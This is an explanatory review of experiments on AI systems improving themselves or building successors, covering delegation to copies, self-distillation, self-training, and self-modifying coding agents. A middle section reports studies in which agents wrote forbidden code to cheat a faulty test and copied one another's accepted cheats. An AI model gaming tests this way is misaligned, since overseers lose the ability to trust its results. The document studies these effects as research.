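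Training mattered because delegating well is a skill. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports tests of recursion without such training. One level of copies raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on a long-text benchmark from 0% to 42.1%. On a simple search for one item in a text, recursion lowered its accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased the time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. With two levels, models kept starting unnecessary copies. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 examples and one run. By contrast, the agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained delegated successfully up to ten levels deep.

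In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs, which she attributes to poor coordination, not poor coding. Two systems that are equally capable alone could therefore differ in how much they gain from working with copies of themselves.

### Comparisons at equal computation

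The recursive agents usually did more work than the single agents, so their results combine the effects of delegation and extra computation. The size of the difference depends on whether one counts text written or total tokens processed. On the hard crafting tasks that both solved, the recursive agent wrote nearly three times as much text but processed only a seventh as many tokens in total, because the single agent had to reread its whole history at every step, and that history grew to hundreds of steps. Much of this rereading takes little computation if the results of earlier reading are stored. On the research questions, the recursive agent used about 28 times as many tokens.

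*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for such comparisons. A group of agents demonstrates a gain from communication only if it beats a baseline without communication that used at least as much of the resource in question. If the group fails to beat such a baseline that used no more than the group did, there was no gain. Any other result is inconclusive.

The crafting and transcript results meet this standard if the resource is the number of steps. Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 attempts at each crafting task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The single agent solved 48% of the hard tasks this way, while the recursive agent solved 88% with about half as many steps. On the transcripts, the best of 25 attempts scored 0.29 on average and took 3.3 times as many steps as the recursive agent, which scored 0.32. Gandhi and colleagues report no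 such baseline for the research questions, so the improvement from 24% to 40% might be due entirely to extra work.

Many published advantages of multi-agent systems disappear in a fairer comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the group had no advantage over several attempts combined. In Choi and colleagues' study of debate, for example, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among the same five agents before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

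Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts. They gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

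They offer an explanation from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on messages.

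Unlike an ideal reader, a real model may overlook facts in a long text. Copies that each read a short piece may then find more of them, which fits the results on the transcripts. The inequality also does not account for the computation needed to extract an answer from available information. In the noughts and crosses example, the rules contained all the information needed for perfect play, but the program that could examine only 100 positions per move still blundered.

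### The 45% threshold

The largest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organizing the work: a single agent, copies working independently, copies under an orchestrator, copies debating as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. According to the preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), every system had the same total iteration limit, so each member of a team was allowed fewer iterations than an agent working alone.

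The effect of teamwork varied enormously with the task. In the table, changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
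| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among copies, since one can read regulatory news while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations. By contrast, a typical crafting task took a single agent three turns to look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item. A team assigned the recipe to one copy, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third copy's work was necessary.

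Two differences could each explain much of why teams failed badly at one crafting game while the recursive agent did very well at another. The hard tasks that Gandhi and colleagues used took hundreds of steps and contained many items that copies could make separately. Their agent had also learned when to delegate, whereas Kim and colleagues fixed the division into agents in advance and used models without special training for working that way.

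From all the configurations together, Kim and colleagues derived a threshold. They fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from measurements of the model, the task and the team. Let z be the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The terms for the number of agents then have a combined coefficient of

0.040 − 0.236z

This is positive only if z is below about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. If a single agent already does better than that, extra agents are unlikely to help. On the software repair and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the data used to fit the equation included these combinations.

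The threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and over that range the threshold moves from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to about 0.7 above it. Each of the 16 combinations had only 20 tasks. The whole equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of teamwork added very little. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

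Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service. They compared a single agent with a team of three copies in about 7,950 simulated conversations. On average, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower. It was also lower in the two cases where the single agent fell below the threshold and the rule predicted a gain. Without a limit on computation, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the copy that planned the work never saw the tools' specifications, and the copy that used the tools often departed from its instructions, so a better-designed team might have done better.

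Yang and Shi also point out that luck can bias the measured gain from adding copies. If a single agent scores well partly by luck, the gain will look too small, because it is calculated by subtracting that lucky score from the team's. The measured gain would therefore fall somewhat as the single agent's score rises, even if capability made no difference.

The threshold depends on the task as well as the model. A system that scores 90% on one benchmark may score 10% on a harder one, so copies might still help a more capable system on harder tasks. For a system designing its successor, those tasks could include research problems it can't yet solve reliably alone.

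### A million voted steps

The Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues shows how far equal copies can get when someone else has done the planning. In earlier tests, a single language model could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, solved it with 20 disks by voting on every move.

Besides putting the strategy into every prompt, the researchers divided the work into single moves. Each copy received the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position in a fixed format. A conventional program read the answers, counted the votes and passed the new position to the next copies. Because the researchers knew the correct answer to every step in advance, they could measure several models' error rates on sample steps and work out which model would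 be cheapest and how many votes ahead an answer had to be to win.

The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they often came from a run that had become confused. In the first two rounds of voting, for which the researchers allowed longer answers, those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. This rule was important because, in the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

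Meyerson and colleagues report that the models often suggested the same strategy when nobody gave them one, so they could have supplied that part of the help themselves. But AI research seldom has a known procedure for reaching the next result, or a list of correct answers for calibrating the votes. In preliminary work, the researchers had copies propose and vote on ways to divide a task, with promising results in multiplying large numbers.

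### Cheating that spreads between copies

The copies in the Towers of Hanoi experiment voted without seeing one another's answers. Copies that share a larger task usually have to read one another's work, so one copy's mistakes can spread to the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. Agents from one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

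If three agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, a majority will cheat in only 1.4% of cases. Suppose instead that the second and third agents see the first one's work, and that each copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time. Whenever the first agent cheats, at least one of the others almost certainly will too. A majority then cheats in about 7% of cases, even if the other two never cheat after seeing honest work, so the vote offers almost no protection.

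Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, the share stayed at 12%.

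Agents can also err for the same reason without seeing one another's work. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Copies that receive the same misleading instruction may all react to it in the same way.

These results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was also a programming problem, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. But the effect was very large in several models, and it makes dividing research among copies riskier. Copies must communicate to build on one another's findings, and they may then adopt one another's mistakes too.

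### From one task to the next

These experiments can show that a group of equal copies completes a task that a single copy would fail, or completes it sooner. Such a result counts against the claim that progress requires a more capable successor, if progress means getting more done. But delegation alone doesn't change the agent's weights, so unless the agent stores something, its next task of the same kind will take as much work as the last.

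Vaid measured how much agents carried over from one problem to the next. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of agents exposed to an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, against 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated after the exposure, against 32% without it. Most of the influence disappeared without the conversation. A useful technique learned from a teammate could be lost in the same way unless the notes described it well.

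*Recursive Agent Optimization* involves a lasting change, to which the copies contributed, because training altered the model's weights. In one test on medium crafting tasks, the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time when each copy had been rewarded for its own subtask, and 79% when all copies had received the top agent's reward. Easier subtasks gave the model something to learn from even when the whole task was still too hard.

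Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, also trained the model to judge the results of its subtasks. Their agents beat strong recursive baselines by an average of 5.4 percentage points on the same crafting benchmark. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to using the same weights to solve and judge subtasks, so that learning to judge them also makes the model better at solving them.

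People still supplied the training procedure and the original tasks, and the agents redesigned neither. Gandhi and colleagues also measured the trained agent's success while it could call on copies, so their main results do not measure how capable a single instance had become. Comparing the trained model with the model it started from, with delegation turned off and the same computation for both, would test the ceiling premise. A test of recursive gain would also have each version produce the next comparable improvement, to see whether the trained one needed less work.

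## Experiments in training a successor on a model's own output

A direct test of the ceiling premise is to have one model write the training data for a second model of the same size, without help from a more capable model, and then compare the two at equal computation per task.

There is a simple reason to expect no gain. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that its successor does. Ordinary training on the model's answers minimises

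−Σ p(y) log q(y)

and this sum is smallest when q = p. With enough data and perfect training, a model that learns from its own unaltered output therefore becomes a copy of itself. For a gain, the training data has to differ from the model's usual output in some useful way. Search can provide such a difference, and so can dividing questions into parts, removing unlikely words or rejecting wrong answers.

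### Search followed by distillation

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned entirely from games against itself. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started with a neural network that played at random and repeated the following loop:

1. For each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win.
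2. A search follows 1,600 lines of play from the position, favouring moves that the network rates highly. This takes about 0.4 seconds and produces new move probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than p.
3. The program plays both sides of a game with π until the rules settle the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z by minimising (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that limits the size of the weights.
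5. The new network guides the next search.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round of training improved its play by only a small amount, and each version learned from games played by its predecessors. Silver and colleagues rated successive versions at 0.4 seconds per move, and the later ones were more capable with the same computation.

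A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, choosing moves without search, reached 3,055. Under the rating formula, that 2,130-point gap means odds of more than 200,000 to one in favor of the full system, so most of the playing strength still depended on search. But distillation had made the network alone nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion and was rated 3,144 using search and 176 graphics processors.

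The training used no human games. The rules let the program work out the exact position after any move and correctly determine the winner of every finished game, however badly both sides had played. The rest came from computation, with 1,600 simulations before each move, and from random choices that varied the games. As with the table of noughts and crosses moves, the gain came from doing the computation in advance, which the description-length bound allows.

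*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same loop under the name Expert Iteration. Its program learned the board game Hex from scratch and beat MoHex 1.0, an established Hex program. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) wrote out how game-playing search programs compared moves, and trained a small language model on the text. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, though the training data contained only games. The teacher was a separate program that played better than the student. Molfetta and colleagues wanted that separation because data that a model writes for itself contains its own errors.

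### The 2018 amplification experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried a similar loop without an outside reward. A model learned from a team of its own copies, in a small practical test of Christiano's theory of capability amplification.

The experiments used five puzzles that a short program can solve. In one, the model received a shuffle of 64 items and had to output an item's position after up to 64 repetitions of the shuffle. The other four were finding the distance between two points in a network, finding the root of a tree, following a chain of variable assignments, and summing a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern.

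A hand-written program called the decomposer split each question into easier ones, gave them to copies of the current model and combined their answers. For example, to find where an item is after 64 shuffles, one can find where it is after 32, then where an item in that position ends up after 32 more. The model was then trained to give the combined answer in a single run.

At first the model answered at random, so the decomposer got useful results only on questions it could answer without the model's help. Once the model had learned those, the decomposer could use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learned next. At each stage, the decomposer and the model together did modestly better than the model alone.

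The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed about twice the computation per question, but it learned from tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it.

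Each successor outperformed the copies that had helped to train it, so the ceiling premise failed on these tasks too. The decomposer provided the outside help, as the rules did in Go. The researchers already knew how to divide each puzzle and combine the parts, and applying a correct method of this kind at every level determines the answer to every question. The experiment did not test whether a model could find such methods for itself, or whether messier problems have them.

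### Students that learn only from an equal's answers

A harder test is to train the student on answers its teacher produced without search or decomposition. In 2018, Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained image classifiers on the outputs of teachers with an identical architecture, and these "born-again" networks outperformed their teachers. One explanation is that a teacher's output contains more information than a label. It may show that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog and nothing like a lorry, which helps the student to generalise. However, the experiment still relied on real pictures and on a teacher trained with human labels.

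Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) did something similar with language models in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on all of its solutions, including the wrong ones. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a model with 30 billion parameters, solved 42.4% of the test problems on the first attempt before training and 55.3% after. On hard problems, the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models in the study improved on the first attempt, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

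Their explanation starts from two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one continuation is right, such as the value that has to follow an equals sign. At a "fork", several continuations could lead to a good solution. A setting called temperature controls how a model chooses between them. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then at temperature T the model picks v with a probability proportional to

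p(v)^(1/T)

A low sampling temperature helps the model avoid errors where only one token is correct, but it also makes the model choose the same token each time at nearly every point where several could work. Raising the temperature adds variety at those points but causes more errors where only one token is correct.

Zhang and colleagues generated the training solutions at a raised temperature but cut off the least likely tokens. At a lock, this leaves little except the right token, and the successor learns to give the others almost no probability. At a fork, several good tokens remain, with more even probabilities. Small gains at locks compound over a whole program, just as errors did in the ten-step task. With 100 locks, raising the accuracy at each from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of getting them all right from 37% to 90%.

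No temperature setting raised the original model's score above 43.5%, so the training did more than adjusting the temperature could. The training also does not seem to have required correct solutions. When the researchers sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, about 62% of the training samples contained no usable code, yet the successor still solved 48.1% of the problems. However, the researchers compared many settings on the same benchmark, so their choice of settings may have introduced some outside feedback.

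A model can improve more by acting as its own teacher than by learning from a more capable one. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes training a model to favour the complete answers that its teacher rates as most probable. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 10.1 and 15.4 points on two benchmarks when it was its own teacher, but 8.5 and 9.8 points with a teacher of 7 billion parameters. With the larger teacher, part of the training went into learning which answers a different model rates as most probable.

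This kind of training is called sharpening. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and two others 30% each. If training raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1, the leading answer rises to 61% and the others fall to 19% each. The successor will then be right much more often than the original model if the leading answer is correct, but much less often if one of the others is.

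The gain may also depend on how much of its ability the model was already using. In *π²* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model learned from its own reasoning on questions about long texts. Its average score with brief reasoning rose from 37.95 to 42.35, about as much as it gained from a larger teacher's reasoning. Training on its own output brought no improvement when the model was set to reason at length.

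### Loss of diversity and caution

In *SPECTRUM* (2026), Long, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on its own unchecked output for five rounds. Each successor became the teacher for the next round.

| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on the first attempt | 37.9% | 41.5% |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 72.0% | 70.4% |
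| Structurally different correct programs per problem, in 64 attempts | 12.8 | 8.5 |

The successor did better on a single attempt but lost a third of its variety, which matters if the next improvement depends on finding something unusual. The Apple recipe kept more of the variety, but single-attempt success fell by 1.85 points over the five rounds. Long and colleagues tested every model at the same temperature, whereas the Apple researchers chose a temperature for each model. Long and colleagues' own method, which temporarily altered the model while it wrote the training data, kept 90% of the variety and most of the gain. They calibrated this method on 50 reference solutions, and each result over the five rounds comes from a single training run.

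A successor trained on a model's output can easily lose methods the model rarely uses, and later generations will have difficulty recovering them. Suppose a model uses a certain method 1% of the time and writes 100 training examples. The chance that none of them contains the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor trained only on those examples has no evidence of the method, so it cannot pass the method on.

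Training a successor on a model's own output can make it worse than its predecessor, a decline that researchers call model collapse. The danger is greatest when the output replaces real data. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text that the one before had written, and the models got steadily worse at predicting real text. Keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller. Adding new human data in every round could make the method viable again.

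Training on correct answers can also do harm. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write two sets of 800 correct answers. The model solved the problems unaided for one set and could see a correct solution while writing the other. Training on the unaided answers lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the guided answers lowered it to 20.2%.

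A model that can see the solution doesn't need to hesitate. In a separate comparison, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" appeared about 183 times in an average unaided answer and 9 times in a guided one. The student learned to write with the same confidence even though it couldn't see the solution, so it stopped checking its answers for mistakes.

Some reported gains come from testing models on the problems they trained on. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a model learned from a copy of itself that had seen a successful solution and the error messages from failed ones. The original study trained and tested on the same programming problems, though it held back some of the tests. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested three models on new problems, the scores fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. Reinforcement learning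 that rewarded the same models for passing tests raised their scores on these problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Testing a model's answers can provide information that the answers alone don't, because a good solution is often easier to recognise than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 by 97. A reliable check can therefore pick out a model's occasional successes, and a successor trained only on those may solve the same problems far more often than its designer did.

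*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports a large gain of this kind. A model wrote software projects, then trained on only those that launched without errors in an automatic test. The share that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in three rounds on kinds of project absent from the training data. The first round added about 5 percentage points, and the next two together added more than 28.

One would expect that acceleration if each successor could make the next improvement more easily. At the starting rate, the model needs about 11 attempts for each project that passes, and at the final rate fewer than three. If the rates on the training tasks were similar, collecting the same number of examples took a quarter of the attempts or fewer by the end. This suggests recursive gain over these few rounds, but it can't continue for long, because no model can pass more than 100% of the time. The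 procedure itself did not improve, because the researchers designed it and kept it fixed.

A successor improves at whatever the check measures. The share of projects that both launched and did what the instructions asked rose from 5.0% to 14.4%, according to a judge that played no part in training. But most of the projects that launched at the end still didn't meet their instructions.

Training on checked answers may change little in the model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose AIME score had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of it.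 Much of the ability was already present in the original model, and training had changed a few token choices that influenced the rest of the answer.

Checking a model's answers cannot help on a problem it never solves, because there is no success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues that progress beyond the original model's range needs some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems. Repeated correction can also help. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), a model had failed all 64 attempts at each of 197 problems. Correcting its failed attempts over up to four rounds produced verified solutions to 147 of the problems, compared with 102 when the researchers used the same number of continuations but corrected each attempt only once. Those solutions could then serve as training data, as the results of search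 did in Go.

### Training without a reliable check

When nobody knows the right answers, a model can reward itself for agreeing with its own majority vote. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what this does in the simplest case, with two possible answers and three attempts per problem. If the model gives one of the answers with probability p, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

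p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. As the reward rises, a model that is right 60% of the time moves towards always being right, but one that is right 40% of the time moves towards always being wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that accuracy rose at first and then fell with every reward they tried that came from a model's own votes or confidence. The timing depended mostly on how well the original model's confidence matched its correctness. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but failed consistently with 512 or more.

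Ding argues that adding problems, which usually makes training safer, can cause collapse here because the problems share parameters. The model's preferences among answers to any one problem receive only a small part of the training signal, whereas every problem reinforces a general tendency, such as favoring a particular number. With more problems, the problem-specific preferences take longer to settle, which gives the general tendency time to take over. The model may then give the same answer to every problem, with perfect agreement but poor accuracy. In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared tendency and caused it by restoring the tendency.

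*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on its own majority answers, the accuracy of those answers kept falling before its performance collapsed. Leaving out the wrong answers kept training stable, but this requires knowing which ones are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting could replace real checks only for models already specialised in mathematics, and rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting. As *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) points out, the teacher and student in self-distillation often make the same errors, as equal copies of a model do when they vote.

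Other results are more favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, used only the consistency of a model's answers and improved two models by 8.5% and 10.7% on average across five mathematics benchmarks. They trained the models in a mode without extended reasoning. In a related method that uses known solutions, Adhinarta and colleagues traced most of the gain to the model learning habits from its own extended-reasoning mode, and the same could be happening here. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in the votes across a whole batch of problems pull the model in a common direction. If they don't, many may cancel out, which would explain how training can help even when many votes are wrong.

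Asking a model to verify its answers can work better than checking whether the answers agree with each other. In experiments by He and colleagues, a reward based on self-verification kept improving the model without the later collapse, although they call this evidence preliminary. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's raw answers can hurt, while training only on answers that pass a strong self-check helps in several fields. In the studies Chen and colleagues survey, models could still usefully correct themselves against explicit requirements, but without outside feedback they mostly failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Research decisions often have no explicit requirements to check, so self-training may be hardest on the work that most affects a model's successors.

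### Weak-to-strong training

A weak model can also train a much stronger one. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels, it performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, far above the model that supplied the labels.

This result is weaker evidence against the ceiling premise than it looks, because the weak model had not built GPT-4. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on far more text and with far more computation than the weak model, and the labels mainly showed it which of its abilities to use. In self-distillation, the student starts with no such advantage. If an AI system ran the whole training of a larger model, that model would be its successor in the full sense, and the system's labeling errors would not by themselves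 stop the successor from surpassing it.

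## Experiments in which agents rewrite or build other agents

Most experiments in which agents build other agents change the scaffold and keep the model fixed, because training a model takes far more computation than editing a scaffold. Coding agents suit this work because their scaffold, which lets a language model read, write and run programs, is itself a program.

### An agent that builds its equal

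The simplest of these experiments produced no gain. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned it into a program that worked without corrections. Monperrus then gave the same specification to the new agent, which wrote another agent that also met it.

If F(s, a) is the program that agent a writes from specification s, the two steps are

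a₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

a₁ = F(s, a₀)

Monperrus counts two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification. By that standard a₁ is equivalent to a₀, and further rounds would only produce more equivalent agents, so the agent is a fixed point of the procedure. The no-gain argument holds here, at least for what the tests cover. Two agents that pass the same tests could still differ in speed or in how often they succeed at harder tasks.

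Monperrus compares the result with a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a machine can run, and compiler writers have long treated it as a milestone when a new compiler can translate its own code. Suppose a new compiler produces faster programs than the old one. The old compiler has to build it the first time, so the first version runs slowly. That version can then compile the same code again, producing a second version that runs faster. A third round only reproduces the second version. Self-compilation thus improves efficiency only once, and all the versions translate programs in the same way.

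Faults can also survive this process. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that malicious code hidden in a self-compiling compiler can reproduce itself in every later version. Monperrus sees the same trust problem in coding agents.

The next agent can be better only if something in the procedure changes. Monperrus proposes changing the specification. Using a more capable model would also help, and so would continuing the search after one agent meets the specification. For example, an agent could write many variants of itself, score them on difficult tasks and build on the best.

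### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran a loop that tested the current agent and stored its results in an archive. The best agent so far then looked through the archive, chose one improvement and wrote it into its own code. The ranking gave half its weight to test scores and a quarter each to cost and speed, so an agent could rank first by being cheaper or faster without being more capable.

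The main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. The first agent fixed 17% of them. The best agent, from round 14, fixed 53%, and the last, from round 15, fixed 51%. From the first agent to the last, the average cost per problem across all the tests fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds, although the last agent processed about a quarter more text. The model, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. If the scaffold counts as part of the system, the agent built a successor that did much better with roughly the same resources, which contradicts the ceiling premise.

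The changes were practical. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and later agents added tools for changing selected lines. In round 9, the agent wrote a tool that finds where a program defines a particular name.

With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by seven points. The score fell from 44% to 27% in one round and reached 53% in the next, so the highest of the 16 scores probably overstates the improvement. Robeyns and colleagues also didn't run a comparison in which the original agent made every change, so the experiment can't show whether the later agents were better designers.

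The self-improvement loop improved the agent little on competition mathematics and advanced science questions. One part of the agent already used o3-mini, a reasoning model that by itself scored 87% on the mathematics test and 79% on the science test, while the whole agent initially averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted reasoning that the model did better alone.

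### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The missing comparison is available for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a test. Their loop has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of one of the parent's failures and proposes a general improvement.
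3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and then 50 more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent with score α and n working offspring gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks has a selection weight of 0.5 before it has any offspring and 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks starts at about 0.05, so weak agents are occasionally selected to produce offspring. This helped, because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

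After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The last column of the table gives the share of new agents in the SWE-bench runs that could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
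| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| Latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

When the original agent made every change, the designer never improved, but the agents it built still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. An agent can therefore build a better agent without first becoming a better designer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls this comparison a fixed-improver control. Any gain beyond what the fixed designer achieves is evidence that revising the designer helped, and here that was 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The larger share of working agents also suggests that the later agents had become better at editing themselves.

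However, the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed designer cost about $10,000. Both had the same number of rounds, but the full run used more computation, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The agents also had outside help from o1, which did the diagnosis and supplied the ideas. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it reasoned better than the other models available. It could see the hidden tests, but they found no sign that the agents had copied answers from those tests.

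Some of the changes, such as a tool for editing individual lines, improved how the agent worked. Others used more computation, including one that had the agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to pick the best result. An agent that succeeds more often because it makes more attempts isn't necessarily more capable with a fixed amount of computation.

The new scaffold sometimes helped other models. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the same model's Polyglot score by only about one point.

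### Testing the designer on a new task

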